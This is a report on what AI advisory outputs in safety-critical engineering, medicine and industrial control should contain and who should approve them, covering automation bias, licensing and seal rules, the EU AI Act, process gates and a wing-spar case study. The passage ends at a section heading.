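# Requirements for safe AI advisory outputs: evidence, calibrated confidence, abstention and a named approver

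## What an AI advisory output is and what it takes to review one

An AI advisory output is a recommendation, diagnosis or assessment that an AI system produces for a person to consider before acting. For example, a maintenance model predicts that a generator will fail within a month, and a planner decides whether to book the repair. A language model checks the load calculation for a beam, and an engineer decides whether to sign the drawing. Mistakes in such work can injure people, so engineers, regulators and researchers have proposed what the output should contain and who should review it before anyone relies on it. Four requirements recur in their proposals: supporting evidence, a stated confidence that matches the system's accuracy, a documented way for the system to decline to give advice, and a named person who approves or rejects the advice.

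### Advice, decisions and automatic action

An advisory output recommends an action, and a person decides whether to take it, perhaps using other information as well. With automatic action, the output goes straight to the valve or circuit breaker, and people learn of it afterwards. Sites can also give a system levels of authority in between. Nine national agencies, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), treat advice and automatic action differently in their joint guidance for industrial plants, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). They suggest that plants put recommendations through their existing change management, the process for reviewing any change to equipment or settings. They urge caution with AI that directly influences control, because a problem can grow before operators notice it.

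Advice is harder to separate from decisions in practice than on paper. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates a score for how likely a person is to repay, and a bank then decides on the loan. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the European Union's highest court, the CJEU, treated the score itself as an automated decision under data protection law wherever the lender draws strongly on it. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the court's reasoning that a low score led the bank to refuse "in almost all cases", and that people would lose legal protection if only the bank's final step counted as the decision. The ruling concerns credit and personal data and does not apply to a chemical plant, but it does suggest asking how often people depart from any adviser's advice. A high rate of agreement proves little by itself, since people should follow a good adviser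 most of the time, so it is more important to ask whether they would have departed from the advice had it been wrong.

### How advice does harm with a person in between

A review protects people only if the reviewer catches the system's mistakes. Suppose, for illustration, that a system overlooks one hazard in twenty and an engineer working alone overlooks one in ten. If their oversights are unrelated, both miss the same hazard once in 200 cases. But if the engineer checks only the hazards that the system listed, the engineer catches none of its oversights, and the pair still miss one in twenty.

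Researchers sort the mistakes people make when using automated advisers into two kinds. A commission error is following wrong advice, either without checking it against other information or despite contradictory information. An omission error is missing a problem because the adviser did not flag it. Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, defines both in similar terms. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance from the FDA, the US regulator of medicines and medical devices, uses the same distinction for software that advises doctors.

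Omission errors are harder to notice because nothing on the screen is false. On 14 August 2003, the alarm software in the control room of FirstEnergy, an Ohio electricity company, failed without any visible sign. Three high-voltage lines touched trees and shut down. The operators saw no alarms and gave little weight to phone calls warning that the grid was deteriorating, according to The Register's (2004) account of the official report. The last alarm had come at 14:14. According to *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), a report by NERC, the North American grid reliability council, more than 90 minutes passed before the operators suspected the software. The blackout that followed cut off 50 million people, and an official task force laid much of the blame on FirstEnergy, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout*. An alarm system is much simpler than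 an AI adviser and makes no recommendations, but people reviewing AI advice can make the operators' mistake of treating silence as a sign that nothing is wrong.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice instead of checking for oneself. An engineer who accepts advice without checking it shows the bias even if the advice is correct. A mistake made after careful checking is not automation bias. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, attribute it partly to limited attention and partly to a wish to save mental effort. They use the term interchangeably with automation complacency, though they note that other researchers distinguish the two. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, link complacency to moments when manual tasks compete for an operator's attention, and automation bias to both omission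 and commission errors when the aid is imperfect. Measuring how strong the bias is among working professionals requires experiments. People can also make the opposite error and ignore correct advice.

Advice can do harm even when every statement in it is true. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) identifies four ways in which an AI system's draft narrows the thinking of engineers who start a safety analysis from it. The draft fixes the categories in which they look for hazards. Checking its items leaves less time to find what it left out. Engineers tend to doubt themselves when they spot a hazard that the draft lacks, and feel reassured when their findings match it. And managers who see a draft appear in minutes shorten the schedule for everything else. For a robot that cares for old people at home, a draft might deal competently with collisions and mechanical faults but omit how a person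 with dementia will respond to a warning light. The argument is theoretical, and its one figure for effort, that 60 to 70 per cent goes to checking the draft, is an estimate. It also concerns analysis at a desk, so it fits a design check better than an alarm in a control room.

### An invented example: the warming reactor

The case in this section is invented. A chemical plant runs a heat-producing reaction in a stirred vessel, and cold water flowing through a jacket around the vessel carries the heat away. The vessel starts to warm. The cooling-water meter shows a drop in flow, but the control system has flagged that meter as suspect. An AI adviser diagnoses a loss of cooling with 90 per cent confidence and suggests cutting the feed of fresh chemicals. It cannot operate the feed valve, so the shift engineer must accept or reject the suggestion.

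Delay is dangerous because a hotter reaction runs faster and gives off heat more quickly. Once the reaction produces heat faster than the jacket removes it, the temperature rise can become self-sustaining, which chemical engineers call thermal runaway. The suggestion to cut the feed seems sensible because it limits the material available to react, but it could still be a poor one. Cold feed absorbs some heat as it enters, so stopping it removes some cooling, and the chemicals already in the vessel keep reacting after the valve closes. If the cooling is fine and the vessel's thermometer has drifted, the plant loses production unnecessarily.

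*ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026), a framework for judging the advice that language models give to industrial plants, uses a similar reactor to argue that a correct diagnosis does not make the proposed action acceptable. The action may break a procedure, rely on a suspect flow reading, exceed the system's authority or come too late. Conversely, a system that has not found the cause may still give good advice if it tells the operator to hold, verify or call for help. The white paper specifies a test method but reports no results for any model, so it shows that these failures are possible but not how common they are.

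Before agreeing to cut the feed, the shift engineer in the invented plant would need to know:

- whether the diagnosis depends on the suspect flow meter or would stand without it
- what other instruments show, such as the current to the cooling pump, the temperature of the water leaving the jacket and a second thermometer in the vessel
- what else could warm the vessel (a stronger feed, a fouled jacket) and whether the system took it into account
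- whether the 90 per cent refers to the diagnosis or to the suggested action, and how often the system has been right at that figure when a sensor was in doubt
- what cutting the feed will do to the temperature over the next few minutes, and whether the operators can reverse it
- how long remains before the vessel reaches the limit at which the separate emergency shutdown acts
- which steps the written procedure puts first, and whether the shift engineer may give the order or must call someone more senior

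Some of this can come with the advice. The engineer has to look elsewhere for the rest, and CISA and its partner agencies recommend training operators to do so, using alternative sensors and what they can see and hear themselves.

### When an output is reviewable

An output is reviewable when a competent person can check, accept or reject it on grounds other than trust in the system. US law applies a similar test to software that advises doctors. The software is exempt from regulation as a medical device only if, among other conditions, doctors can independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on the software. The FDA recommends that developers state the intended use and users, list the inputs the software needs, explain plainly how they built and validated it, and provide the patient's details, flagging any missing or corrupted data. This guidance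 is not binding, and it covers which products the agency regulates, not whether a particular recommendation is safe.

Whether a person can review an output depends on the time and skill available as much as on what the output contains. In the FDA's view, software for urgent decisions fails the test because a clinician is unlikely to have time to review anything. The agency intends to leave alone a program that estimates a patient's future cardiovascular risk from blood pressure, smoking and similar facts, but to keep regulating one that predicts an event within the next 24 hours. By the same reasoning, one engineer with only a few minutes might be unable to review the reactor advisory even if its evidence were complete.

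### The four requirements

Supporting evidence is the readings, documents and reasoning that give the reviewer grounds to believe the advice, along with the source and condition of each. In the invented case, the advisory should show the flow reading with its suspect flag beside it. Without evidence, an engineer can only trust the system or refuse it, and trusting it is how commission errors happen. A fluent explanation is no substitute for evidence because, as Misra and colleagues point out, a rationale can sound credible when the action is unsafe.

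An advisory output should state how confident the system is, and that confidence should be calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the system is right. Of all the diagnoses the system marks at 90 per cent, for example, about nine in ten should prove correct. People are more likely to accept wrong advice when confidence is overstated, and to pass over correct advice when it is understated. If the system gives no indication of confidence, the engineer cannot tell a guess from a near certainty.

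A reviewer also has to check what the system does when it cannot support a recommendation. Abstention means stating that no recommendation is being given, why, and what to do next. For the reactor, the output might read, "We cannot give a recommendation because the flow meter is unreliable and loss of cooling is unconfirmed. Send someone to the pump and call the shift manager." A system that has to answer every time will produce guesses that look like its other advice, and the CISA guidance warns that AI can fabricate plausible but false information. A system that stops giving output without warning is no safer, because its users may not notice, just as the Ohio operators did not notice in 2003 that their alarms had failed.

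An approver is the identified person with authority to accept or reject an advisory output, and whose decision is recorded. Naming one is meant to create accountability, the duty to explain and justify a decision to someone who can impose consequences. This definition follows Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), which concerns European public bodies and argues that openness is not enough, because someone must also be able to question the decision-maker and pass judgement. A log of approvals therefore doesn't create accountability if nobody examines it. Without an approver, each person on the shift can assume that someone else has checked the output, and after an accident nobody can explain why the feed stayed on. CISA and its partners state that humans are ultimately responsible for functional safety, but a plant's managers still have to decide which person is responsible.

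### Where opinions divide

People who want AI advice to be safe disagree about what makes it safe. Some think a named professional must answer for every output, much as a licensed engineer answers for a drawing. Others rely on tests and rules that stop a bad output before anyone acts on it, and expect little from a reviewer at the end. Misra and colleagues argue that each output must carry a record that others can check. Still others would relax the approval requirement where waiting does harm, for example where a reactor could overheat before anyone signs.

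They disagree on four questions. Do reviewers catch wrong advice, and does supporting evidence help them do so? Is a system's stated confidence reliable, and do people use it well? When should a system decline to advise, and who handles those cases? Does naming an approver improve decisions or only assign blame?

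## The view that a named professional must answer for every output

Many engineers and licensing officials think that a named professional should answer for every AI output that affects safety. A system can generate an explanation of its advice, but it cannot be fined by a court or struck off by a licensing board. A person who faces those penalties has a reason to check the work before approving it. Supporters want one person to hold this duty, preferably someone with a licence, because that person would risk their career by giving in to an employer's pressure to hurry.

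The ACEC Research Institute's *Leading Through AI Risk* (2026) reports broad support for this view in US engineering. The institute, an arm of the trade association for engineering companies, interviewed 21 people from engineering firms, public clients, technology vendors, consultancies, insurers, law firms and licensing authorities. They agreed that engineers remain responsible for their work however much AI they use. The lawyers and insurers said that a wrong output creates liability when an engineer relies on it without proper review. Interviewees generally wanted firms to document the engineer's judgement, including which of the AI's assumptions the engineer accepted, but saw no need to log every exchange with the AI. The institute chose people with experience of AI adoption and cautions that the interviews cannot measure how common these opinions are.

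### Responsible charge and the engineer's seal

US states license engineers and reserve certain work for them. The engineer who approves such work must be in responsible charge of it. The model law of NCEES, the national council of state licensing boards, defines responsible charge as direct control and personal supervision of the work. The National Society of Professional Engineers adds that the engineer takes part from conception to completion, and either makes the engineering decisions or directs the people who make them. Reviewing drawings that someone else has finished is not enough.

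Engineers accept this responsibility by putting a personal stamp, called a seal, on the final documents. The *2005 Missouri Revised Statutes* (2005), for example, require engineers to seal the plans, specifications and reports that they prepare or personally supervise, and hold them personally responsible for the contents. An engineer who seals a design is therefore also responsible for the parts that a colleague or an AI system produced.

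A language model can deliver a complete calculation in one step, which leaves the engineer with the kind of late review that the society's definition rejects. To stay in responsible charge, the engineer would have to frame the problem, choose the inputs and the method, and direct the revisions. At least one court has been more lenient about late review. In *Bruce F. Bird, P.E., Respondent v. Missouri Board of Architects*, the Supreme Court of Missouri sided unanimously with an engineer who had reviewed an architect's plans, modified them to win the city's approval and sealed them. The court held that he had thereby met his duty to take full responsibility for the contents. But the plans came from a fellow professional, and a court might expect more of someone who seals the work of a machine.

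### What the licensing bodies require when engineers use AI

In 2025, NCEES adopted Position Statement 6.10 on the responsible use of AI. Under it, licensed professionals keep ultimate responsibility for decisions and must not use AI to work outside their competence. They must also independently check that AI outputs are accurate before using them. The results should be verifiable, with methods, data sources and assumptions clearly documented. The statement has no legal force by itself. The Idaho licensing board sent it to the state's engineers in *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026) and noted that Idaho had not adopted it into law or rule.

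The statement does not define an independent check. A hand calculation from the original loads would clearly qualify. Asking a second AI model the same question might not, because two models trained on similar material can make the same mistake.

North Carolina's licensing board set a more demanding test in July 2025. Its *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (2025) require a licensee who uses AI to be able to reproduce the output independently of any AI program. Licensees must also oversee all input data, and should use only data they have verified as accurate and complete. The board expects them to keep records of inputs, processing methods and validation, and to avoid using AI on projects where they lack established competence.

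The test requires an engineer to be able to reproduce an output, but the board expects actual reproduction only "if necessary". An engineer who knows how to calculate the load on a beam can let an AI system do it and then check the result. The test excludes only AI programs, so the engineer can use conventional structural software for that check.

The rule clearly forbids an engineer who has only designed roads from using AI to design a bridge. It also seems to forbid sealing conclusions that no person could reach unaided. Suppose a system predicts from the histories of thousands of machines that a generator will fail within a month. An engineer can examine the vibration readings and conclude that a bearing is worn, but cannot derive the date. The engineer could open the machine because of the prediction and then seal a report on what the inspection found. Sealing the prediction itself would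 break the rule, even if the system had a better record than any engineer. The rule is therefore most restrictive where AI could add the most to what engineers already know.

An engineer can sometimes check an AI system's output without being able to produce it. For example, a system might search a million layouts for a roof and propose one that uses much less steel. The engineer can show by ordinary calculation that the roof will stand, but could not have found that layout alone. A literal reading of the guidelines would exclude this layout. It would even exclude a routine calculation if "the output" meant the exact wording, since many models answer the same question differently each time. A more workable reading is that the engineer must be able to reach the same engineering conclusion by another method, which would allow the roof.

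The North Carolina guidelines suit a design office better than a control room. In the invented reactor case, the adviser draws on a flow meter that the control system has marked as suspect. Under the guidelines' rule about verified data, a licensee should not give the adviser that reading until someone has confirmed it, and there may not be time. The guidelines also apply to licensees who provide engineering or surveying services, and a shift engineer may not hold a licence.

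### The Hyatt Regency walkways

Engineers still teach the collapse at the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City as a lesson in professional responsibility. Two walkways crossed the lobby, one at the fourth floor and the other directly below it at the second. In the original design, both hung from the roof on the same six steel rods. Each rod passed through a beam in the upper walkway and continued down to the lower one, with a nut and washer supporting each beam from below. The steel fabricator replaced each long rod with two shorter ones, one from the roof to the upper walkway and one from the upper walkway to the lower. The change was meant to simplify assembly, according to *Hyatt Regency Walkway Collapse*, an account on Engineering.com.

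The change doubled the load on the upper connections. It was as if two people were hanging from a rope and the lower one let go and grabbed the upper one's ankles. The rope would carry the same weight, but the upper person's hands would have to hold both people.

On 17 July 1981, about a year after the hotel opened, the connections gave way and both walkways fell into a crowded lobby, killing 114 people. For a federal inquiry, *Investigation of the Kansas City Hyatt Regency Walkways Collapse*, Marshall, Pfrang and colleagues (1982) tested replicas and pieces of the wreckage. From a videotape shot minutes before the collapse, they estimated that 63 people had been standing on the two walkways. The most heavily loaded connection was carrying only 31 per cent of the load that a connection built to the city's code should have withstood. The original design also broke the code, with about 60 per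 cent of the required strength, but it would have held the people there that evening.

Nobody had calculated whether the changed connection was strong enough. At GCE, the structural engineering firm, Daniel Duncan was in charge of the project under the firm's president, Jack Gillum, whose seal was on the structural drawings. The Missouri Court of Appeals' *Duncan v. Missouri Bd. for Architects, Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors* (1988) records that Duncan told the architects the connection was safe without doing the calculations needed to check. Gillum had sealed a crucial drawing without reviewing it or making sure that anyone else had.

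The two companies had also misunderstood each other. Duncan testified that he meant the fabricator to design the connections, but his final drawings left out load figures that had been in his preliminary sketches. The fabricator thought the connection design was finished and prepared its detailed drawings on that assumption. GCE's policy called for a thorough check of connections like these, whose failure would bring down the whole structure. But a technician checked only sizes and materials, according to *The Hyatt Regency Disaster Revisited* (Rechtien, 2014). Marshall and colleagues found that the changed drawings nevertheless bore the stamps of the contractor, the structural engineer and the architect.

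The state licensing board brought its case in February 1984. After 27 days of hearings, a commission found both engineers grossly negligent, and the board revoked their licences and the firm's certificate. The appeal court upheld the decision in January 1988. Gillum had argued that engineers customarily left such connections to the fabricator. According to Rechtien, an engineer and lawyer, the court answered that Gillum had made himself responsible for the connections by sealing the plans, whether or not he designed them. It also held that engineers owe greater care when a mistake could do greater harm. Unlike someone suing for negligence, the board did not have to prove that each failing had caused the collapse.

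The case supports using the seal to assign responsibility. Although several people contributed to the error, Gillum could not shift the blame to his employee, the fabricator or common practice in his trade. An engineer who seals an AI system's calculation could expect similar treatment, and it would help little to argue that everyone in the office trusts the software.

The seal failed as a safeguard. Gillum's seal and all three stamps were in place before the walkways fell, and the penalties came years later. A short calculation would have exposed the fault, but a stamp looks the same whether or not anyone has done the calculation. The collapse shows that a licensing system with severe penalties can still let an unchecked drawing through. One disaster cannot show how many mistakes engineers catch because they fear losing their licences. Experiments on accountability address that question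 more directly.

### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act also requires people to oversee high-risk systems, but it gives them a different job. *Article 14*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, spot malfunctions, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system safely. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, particularly when the system makes recommendations that people will act on.

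Under *Article 26*, as the European Commission publishes it, the organisations that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. They must normally keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think that using the system as instructed creates a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities.

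These articles require less than the engineering profession does. The overseer does not have to hold a professional licence, put a name on each output or approve it before use. The only approval rule covers systems that identify people remotely from physical features such as their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the organisation acts on it, with exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum. In the opinion article *AI’s human in the loop means you*, McClune (2026) complains that nobody says exactly who the overseer is. McClune writes that at many companies the job falls to someone who already works there, or to a former employee hired back as a contractor.

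Neither article applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main duties for high-risk systems, which were due to begin in August 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include critical infrastructure and employment, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by the relevant date, and later units of the same model, are exempt unless their design changes significantly. Developers and users of systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030.

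The same regulation narrowed the definition of a safety component, one of the main routes by which a system becomes high-risk. A component now counts if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Systems that only assist users will not automatically count, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The adviser in the invented reactor case may or may not count, because it only makes suggestions but exists partly to warn of a dangerous loss of cooling. Even if it did, Articles 14 and 26 would apply only if it belonged to a product or use listed in the Act. Plants that buy AI advisers therefore cannot assume that European law will require a competent overseer.

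### Health insurers' refusals

Two US states have gone further for one kind of decision, a health insurer's refusal to pay for care that it considers medically unnecessary. *California SB 1120*, signed into law in September 2024, prohibits an AI system from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, must decide after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. When an insurer refuses a request, its letter to the requesting physician must give the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible.

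The Arizona Legislature's *House Bill 2175* (2025), which took effect in July 2026, requires an insurer's medical director to review each such denial individually and exercise independent medical judgement. The director may not rely solely on recommendations from any other source. The bill's sponsor, Julie Willoughby, said that the decision must come from a licensed physician, "not an anonymous program", according to Fox News. An earlier version banned the use of AI to deny claims, but the final law never mentions AI. A director who simply copies a recommendation breaks the law whether it came from a computer or a junior colleague.

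California's requirement of a name and number comes closer to full accountability, because the treating physician can call the person responsible and ask for reasons. Arizona's wording addresses automation bias more directly, though "solely" doesn't specify how much weight the director may give to a recommendation. Neither law sets a minimum review time, which matters because insurers have signed off decisions en masse in the past. Doctors' organisations promoted both laws. The California Medical Association sponsored California's, according to The Almanac's *Becker bill targets use of AI in denying health claims* (2024), and the Arizona Medical Association's *Keeping Healthcare Human* (2026) describes Arizona's as the association's own initiative. Their members stand to gain when insurers refuse less care, so their support is weak evidence that the laws improve decisions.

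### Whether a capable reviewer still gains from AI

Engineers who must be able to reproduce everything an AI system gives them can still save time by using it, because checking an answer can take much less work than producing it. Finding the two prime numbers that multiply to make 8,633 takes many attempts, but anyone given 89 and 97 can confirm the answer with one multiplication. Designing the Hyatt walkways was a large job, but an engineer looking at the changed drawing needed only a short calculation to see that the upper connections would have to carry the weight of both walkways. If a design takes an engineer ten hours and a proper check takes two, an AI system that drafts it in minutes saves almost eight hours, and the engineer can still answer for the result.

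Reviewing an AI system's output saves less time when the danger lies in what the output leaves out. The engineer can find a hazard missing from the system's list only by searching the plant from scratch, which may take nearly as long as writing the list.

The professional also needs enough time to check the advice, which is why the FDA's independent-review test excludes software for urgent decisions. Some urgent advice may still be quick to check. In the invented plant, the shift engineer could check the diagnosis against the cooling pump's current and a second thermometer in less than a minute if both readings were on the screen. It is harder to check whether cutting the feed is the right response, and the engineer would need to have worked that out before the vessel began to warm.

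A reviewer's skill may not last, either. The ACEC Research Institute expects that as AI improves, its errors will become subtler and reviewers will need more expertise to find them. It also warns that AI is changing how engineers develop judgement. Young engineers have traditionally learned by doing the routine calculations that firms now hand to software. North Carolina's guidelines require competence gained through education and experience, but do not require licensees to keep practising without AI. An engineer who has approved AI calculations for ten years might still hold a licence but no longer be able to pass the board's test.

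## The view that checks belong in the process, not with a reviewer

Some researchers and engineers doubt that a reviewer can make AI advice safe, even one who could lose a licence over a mistake. Reviewers tire, run short of time and forget skills they seldom use, and a system that is usually right gives them little practice at finding errors. These critics would rather build checks into the process and show in advance how strong they are. The main example is a gate, a rule that an output must pass before people may use it.

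A gate applies the same rule to every output, and engineers can test it by feeding it outputs with known faults and counting how many get through. A firm could test its reviewers similarly by slipping faulty drawings into their work, but the result might not hold when they are busier. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that carry out scientific research, treats human oversight as another stage of verification whose reliability somebody has to establish. It adds that developers rarely measure whether people rely on deployed systems to the right degree.

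At the Hyatt Regency, an unchecked drawing got through despite a seal and three stamps. A gate in the process could have held back every drawing until the file contained load calculations showing that each connection met the city's code. Both the original connection and the changed one would have failed that test.

### Green's case against oversight rules

Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. The paper argues that evidence suggests people cannot do the oversight these policies require, so the policies make faulty tools look acceptable without fixing them.

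Suppose a benefits office wants to buy software that flags fraudulent claims but is often wrong. The office would struggle to defend the purchase if the software cut off payments by itself. If a caseworker has to approve each flag, the office can say that a person decides. But a caseworker who cannot tell correct flags from wrong ones will let the same mistakes through, and will probably take the blame when one is discovered, while the vendor and the managers who bought the software avoid responsibility. In that case the oversight rule has done harm, because without it the office might not have bought the software.

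Green would have the main decision made when an agency adopts a tool, rather than each time the tool produces an output. The agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the task and provide evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then review the justification through a democratic process, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only after approval.

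The argument is strongest where the overseer has no independent way to check the output. A caseworker cannot look up whether a person will commit fraud next year, whereas an engineer can recalculate the load on a beam. The argument also concerns public bodies, and a chemical company has no obvious equivalent of democratic approval. But a company could easily adopt the demand for evidence. Before buying an AI adviser, a plant could give its shift engineers wrong diagnoses in a simulator and count how many they reject.

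Other critics of weak oversight would repair it instead. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements that keep the appearance of human control while weakening it in practice. Its remedies include a minimum budget for reviewing safety-critical decisions, access to the primary evidence, and a named person responsible for the deployed system's safety from end to end. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which grew out of a 2025 Dagstuhl research seminar, treats human oversight as one layer of a larger risk management system because human oversight cannot deal with every risk. Both positions allow an organisation to use reviewers and gates together.

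### Guards and second systems

Engineers usually trust a critical component because they understand how it behaves in every circumstance. They seldom understand a machine-learning system that well, so they have to test it from the outside, which gives them much less confidence. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) argue that the design around such a component must make up for this lack of confidence. The target for a critical system may be less than one dangerous failure in a billion hours, and they say that engineers cannot reach it by trying harder at the methods that produce everyday reliability.

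One of their solutions is a guard, a separate program that checks the component's behaviour while it runs. Engineers can make strong claims about a guard when a result is hard to produce but simple to check. The guard may need little information about what it protects. A nuclear plant's protection system, for example, enforces limits on a few quantities, such as pressure, temperature and coolant flow, without modelling the core in detail. In the invented reactor case, the separate emergency shutdown is a guard because it acts at a fixed limit, whatever the AI adviser has diagnosed.

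Another solution is a diverse secondary, a second system that a different team develops independently to do the same job, so that engineers can compare the two results. Bloomfield and Rushby have little doubt that this makes the overall system more reliable, but say it is very hard to work out by how much. As with a system and its reviewer, the gain depends on whether the two systems miss different hazards, which engineers cannot assume.

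Designers also have to decide how often to check an AI system during a long task. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Ineliminable Anchor*, show how to calculate the longest acceptable gap between checks. If each step has a 95 per cent chance of being right when all the earlier ones were, the chance that every step is right is about 51 per cent after 13 steps and below half after 14. A designer who wants at least even odds of reaching each check without an error must therefore check at least every 13 steps. These figures are illustrative, and a safety-critical task would need a much stricter target. Li and colleagues would also check before any step that people cannot undo, since even a perfect inspection at the end would come too late.

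### How Tan assigns a check to each piece of work

*Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (Tan, 2026) turns these ideas into a procedure for an engineering office. Tan, an engineer at Queen's University Belfast, objects that reviewing every AI contribution in the same way does not by itself record what the reviewer checked or against which standard. The office would instead divide a job into units of work, each small enough to need only one kind of check. Writing a report, for example, might be split into one unit where software compares the numbers with the original calculations and another where an engineer judges whether the text is clear and complete.

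For each unit, the office writes down the requirement that the result must satisfy. Requirements are usually in ordinary language, and competent experts may disagree about whether a result meets one. Where possible, the office also adopts a formal version, a test that gives a yes or no answer for any result. Someone with authority approves the formal version, states which part of the requirement it covers and gives it a version number. For example, the requirement that a footbridge should feel steady might become a rule that its deck must sink less than a set distance under a given load. A bridge could meet that rule and still sway sideways, so approving a formal version does not prove that it captures the requirement.

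The gate compares the AI system's result with the formal version. If the result passes, the office can use it. If not, the work goes to a fallback the office chose beforehand, such as another attempt, an engineer doing the work by hand, or a referral to someone with authority. Tan points out that rejecting a bad result does not produce a good one, so the fallback needs its own evidence.

The office then uses Tan's procedure to decide whether AI should take part and how. If an established tool already does the job and AI would add nothing worthwhile, the office keeps the tool. If AI cannot help or the rules forbid it, people do the work without AI. If AI may help but may not produce the final result, it advises an authorised person. If AI may produce the result, the office uses a deterministic check, which is a program that always gives the same verdict on the same result. If the office has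 no such program, it uses a statistical gate, and if it has neither, a person must accept or reject the AI system's draft. A checking program counts only if it has already been written.

| Arrangement | What it guarantees | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic check of an AI result | Every result that passes satisfies the approved formal version, if the checking program is sound | Whether the formal version captures the requirement |
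| Statistical gate on AI results | At a stated level of confidence, the error rate among admitted results stays below one limit and the share admitted stays above another | Whether any particular result is right |
| Person adjudicates an AI draft | Nobody releases the draft without an authorised person's recorded acceptance | Whether that person is right |
| AI assists a person | An authorised person produces the result, and the record identifies the AI's advice | Whether that person is right |
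| Retained tool | The established tool produces the result, and no AI output replaces it | Whether the engineering model suits the question |
| No AI | No AI output contributes to the result | Whether the work is right |

With a deterministic check, a poor AI model wastes time but does not make the accepted results less safe. This holds only if the checking program is sound, meaning it never accepts a result that breaks the formal version of the requirement. A sound program may still reject good results, and it is useless if it rejects nearly everything.

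The office needs a statistical gate when applying the formal version requires an expert or an expensive test, and it cannot do that for every result. Experts judge a sample of results, and the office uses their verdicts to set a pass mark on a cheaper signal. The gate limits selective risk, the error rate among the results it admits. It must also achieve a minimum coverage, the share of cases in which it admits a result, because a gate could avoid all errors by admitting nothing. Setting the pass mark takes a large sample of similar cases, so the method does not work for a one-off design. The office must also repeat the exercise whenever the AI model changes significantly.

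Agreement between several AI models is no substitute for that sample. Tan cites research on more than 350 language models whose errors were substantially correlated, and highly so among the larger and more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A second language model may therefore be a weak diverse secondary.

When a person releases the result, the office can prove who accepted it, that they had the authority, and what evidence they consulted, but this does not limit how often the person is wrong. The AI system's draft may have led them to accept its mistake, and Tan notes research in which automation bias affected experts as well as beginners. Tan does not rank the arrangements from weak to strong, because a narrow rule that software checks perfectly may protect people less than an engineer's broader judgement.

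### The wing-spar test

Tan tried the framework on a 2.4-metre aluminium segment of an aircraft's wing spar, the main beam that runs along the inside of a wing. Tan divided the structural analysis into 17 units of work. In one unit, AI produced a result for a deterministic check. Established software did six units. Tan accepted or rejected AI-drafted material in four more, and made the decision with AI advice in the other six. No unit used a statistical gate, because a single study doesn't have the recurring cases needed to calibrate one.

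The deterministic check covered a program that draws the spar in three dimensions. Claude Opus 5.5, a language model made by Anthropic, wrote the program without access to Tan's reference design or the gate's code. The gate ran the program, measured the resulting shape, and compared features such as hole positions with the approved specification to within a thousandth of a millimetre. Tan had already tested the gate on 32 cases. It rejected all 15 that were deliberately spoiled, including one with a hole a single millimetre out of place. Claude's program passed all 23 checks at the first attempt. If it had failed three times, an engineer would have written a replacement, which would have had to pass the same gate. Tan stresses that one success is not evidence of how reliably the model writes such programs.

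Conventional software then calculated the stresses using finite-element analysis, which divides a part into a mesh of small pieces and solves the equations for all of them together. Engineers repeat the calculation with a finer mesh and rely on the answer only if it has stopped changing much. Before the run, Tan had decided to accept a stress value only if it changed by no more than 5 per cent between the medium mesh, with 12,152 pieces, and the fine one, with 47,046.

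The software did not pass the stress criteria and referred them to Tan's judgement, because the stress result had not settled. In the flanges, the wide strips along the top and bottom of the spar, the stress under the heaviest load was 246.5 megapascals, below the 469 at which the metal would begin to deform permanently. But on the medium mesh the figure had been 182.6, a change of 25.9 per cent of the final value. The software did pass the spar against buckling, where the result had settled to within about 0.1 per cent and was more than three times the required minimum.

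A reviewer who saw only 246.5 against a limit of 469 might well have approved the design. The refusal also exposed a gap in the rule. Tan had excluded the end where the model clamps the spar, expecting misleading stress peaks there, but the highest remaining stress appeared at the opposite end, where the model applies the load. When Tan later left out both ends, the flange stress changed by only 0.2 per cent. The stress in the stiffeners, the ribs that brace the spar, remained unsettled even after a similar adjustment. Tan left the rule and the verdict as they were, because changing the rule after seeing the results would have made it worthless as a check.

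Tan also applied the framework to the record of an earlier run of the same analysis, from April 2026. None of its 22 items had all the evidence the framework requires. The record described some checks as formal or statistical verification, but the surviving evidence indicates they were human judgements that nobody had written down. An office that believes it has replaced reviewers with gates may still be relying on reviewers.

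This is a single case, and Tan devised the framework, approved the criteria and made the judgements. The study included no comparison with engineers working in the usual way, so it cannot show whether gates catch more mistakes than reviewers or save time. It does show that an office can set its rules in advance and keep to them when a favourable number makes it tempting not to.

### What the security agencies advise for industrial plants

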